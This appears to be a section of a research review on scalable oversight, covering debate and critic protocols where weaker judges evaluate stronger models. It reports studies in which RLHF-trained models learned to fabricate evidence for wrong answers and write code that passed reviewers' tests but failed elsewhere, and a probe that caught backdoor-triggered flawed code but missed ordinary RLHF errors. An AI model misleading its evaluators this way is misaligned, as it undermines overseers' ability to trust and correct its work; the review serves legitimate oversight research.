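*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in which the judge sees everything that the debaters see. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models. The questions came from nine datasets, with 128 from each. Judges again did better with debate than with a single adviser. But on text questions with no hidden source, debate was hardly better than the judge answering alone. On these questions, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference,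 and both the weakest judge and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse. TruthfulQA was one of these datasets, but the main comparison pools it with mathematics, logic and exam questions, so it can't show how debate affects the judging of misconceptions.

The study also covered the more realistic case in which the adviser argues for the answer it thinks correct. On the questions with no hidden source, its answer was correct 84% of the time. The judges found it about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. A judge that always agreed with this adviser would be 84% accurate, but it would accept all the adviser's errors, and training on its verdicts would reinforce them. When another model had to argue the opposite case, judges caught the errors much more often but also rejected correct answers somewhat more often.

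### Human errors after training on approval

The models in the debate experiments were not trained to win over the judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how such training affects human overseers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that score highly with a reward model or another stand-in for human approval. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on questions about long stories and one on programming problems. People then judged answers from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each story question and 10 minutes for each program.

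Training raised human approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely raised correctness. The table's last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Human error rate before | Human error rate after | Rise in false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
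| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

Each story question had only two options, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The trained model had learned to pick out or invent evidence for its wrong answers. On the programming problems, it wrote less readable programs that passed the tests the reviewers wrote but failed in some other cases.

The conditions made people easy to mislead. Reviewers had only three minutes for a story of about 5,000 tokens, although they had the text in front of them. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests. This approximated reviewers' own testing, which averaged 2.4 simple tests. The models are also old and small. Still, nobody had instructed them to mislead people.

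Wen and colleagues also found a case in which the transfer assumption fails. They tested a detection method that reads a model's internal states. It had an AUC of 0.993 at identifying flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger, but it did no better than chance on incorrect programs from a model trained with ordinary RLHF. An evaluator who had seen only the first result would have had good reason to trust the method.

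### Tests with newer models

The studies from 2022 to 2024 used models that are now far behind the frontier. In those designs, the single adviser sometimes had to defend an answer it thought wrong, which made it an easy baseline to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and removed this requirement. In its version of debate, a stronger model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem, and a program supplies the correct label.

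The table shows the share of problems each model solves alone and how much adding the critic changes the judge's macro-F1 (a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally).

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Solved by stronger model | Solved by judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
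| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

In the three pairs that improved, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The gain depended on the prompt, and the larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique was enough.

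Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs without a significant gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked far less of the work once a critic was present. The researchers treat this rule as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. The two conditions also failed together, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of either one.

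The gains may also shrink as the difference in ability grows. Engels and colleagues tested four oversight games in 2025. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength, but every method did worse as the overseen model became stronger.

Other work suggests that the advisers can cooperate instead of arguing as opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced debate with a protocol in which two stronger models try to resolve their disagreement before a weaker judge decides. The protocol beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. The main judges were small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The protocol depends on disagreement, however, so it can do little when both advisers have learned the same misconception.

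*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is the closest test of an overseer who starts with a false belief. It covered 10 scientific and technological discoveries in five experiments with 507 human participants and more than 40 others with weaker models as judges. Some of the models had simulated prior beliefs that were wrong. The human judges corrected themselves through debate, and those with lower confidence improved more. Results for the models ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy, and in most settings they showed no comparable improvement.

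This is discouraging for using a weaker model in place of a person, at least when the model starts with a wrong belief. But the researchers simulated those beliefs, and argument may have a different effect on a misconception that a model learned from thousands of passages. If lower confidence makes correction easier, the misconceptions that people hold most firmly will also be the hardest to correct.

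### When a critic adds information

The mixed results are easier to understand if we separate a critic's verdict from the content of its critique. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are true and a critic objects to all 100. Its verdicts are then no evidence about which answers are true. The content of the critiques won't help either if the judge relies on how convincing they sound and the critic is equally convincing about true and false answers.

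Now suppose the judge can check what each objection points to. It confirms 30 of the 40 real flaws and wrongly confirms 3 of the 60 invented ones, so it accepts 57 true answers and 10 false ones. The share of true answers among those it accepts rises from 60% to 85%. The critic's verdicts were useless, but its objections saved the judge from having to search for the flaws itself.

When reviewing code, a critic can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through that input. Verified quotations served the same purpose in the story debates. Critics of factual answers often have nothing comparable to offer. For example, a critic might object to the true answer about gum by claiming that "the body can't digest gum base, so it can't get rid of it". The first half of that claim is correct and the whole sounds reasonable, so a judge that already accepts the misconception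 will probably agree.

A better critic could counter the misconception about gum by pointing out that the body can't digest much dietary fibre either, yet fibre leaves within days. This critique adds information because it connects the disputed claim to one that the judge can test independently.

### Whether checking is easier than answering

The case for oversight by weaker judges rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is quick. Saunders and colleagues compare this to complexity theory, where many problems have no known quick method of solution, but a proposed solution is quick to verify. One of their test tasks was a puzzle in which a solution has to satisfy a long list of conditions, so a critic can refute a wrong solution by naming a single condition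 it breaks.

Without a source, checking a fact may require the same knowledge as recalling it. A judge that doesn't know someone's date of birth can't confirm it by calculation, and one that has learned the wrong date will reject the right one. The results of Krumdick and colleagues are consistent with this, but many of their questions also required calculation, so the results don't test recall alone.

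Even without a source, checking an answer can be slightly easier than producing one. A model may recognise a name it would not have produced. It can also notice that an answer contradicts other facts it knows, for example by dating a book before its author's birth. These checks work better on invented details than on misconceptions.

A source makes a claim much easier for a judge to check. Finding the page that settles the claim can take many searches, but checking that a quoted passage appears on that page takes seconds. A critic whose training lets it identify a false claim can therefore help most by finding a passage that the judge can read.

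Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some questions don't break down into easier ones. Their example is how to solve climate change, which raises complex economic questions that may depend on predictions about the climate.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a protocol for a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Acceptance depends only on whether the answer passes a series of checks, not on how persuasive the model is in general. Each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most 30% for each of four independent checks, a false claim has less than a 1% chance of passing all four.

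Misconceptions can make the checks less independent, because one false belief about gum can produce all four passes. Comparing gum with fibre and reading a medical source would be more independent checks, because an error in one would not by itself cause an error in the other.
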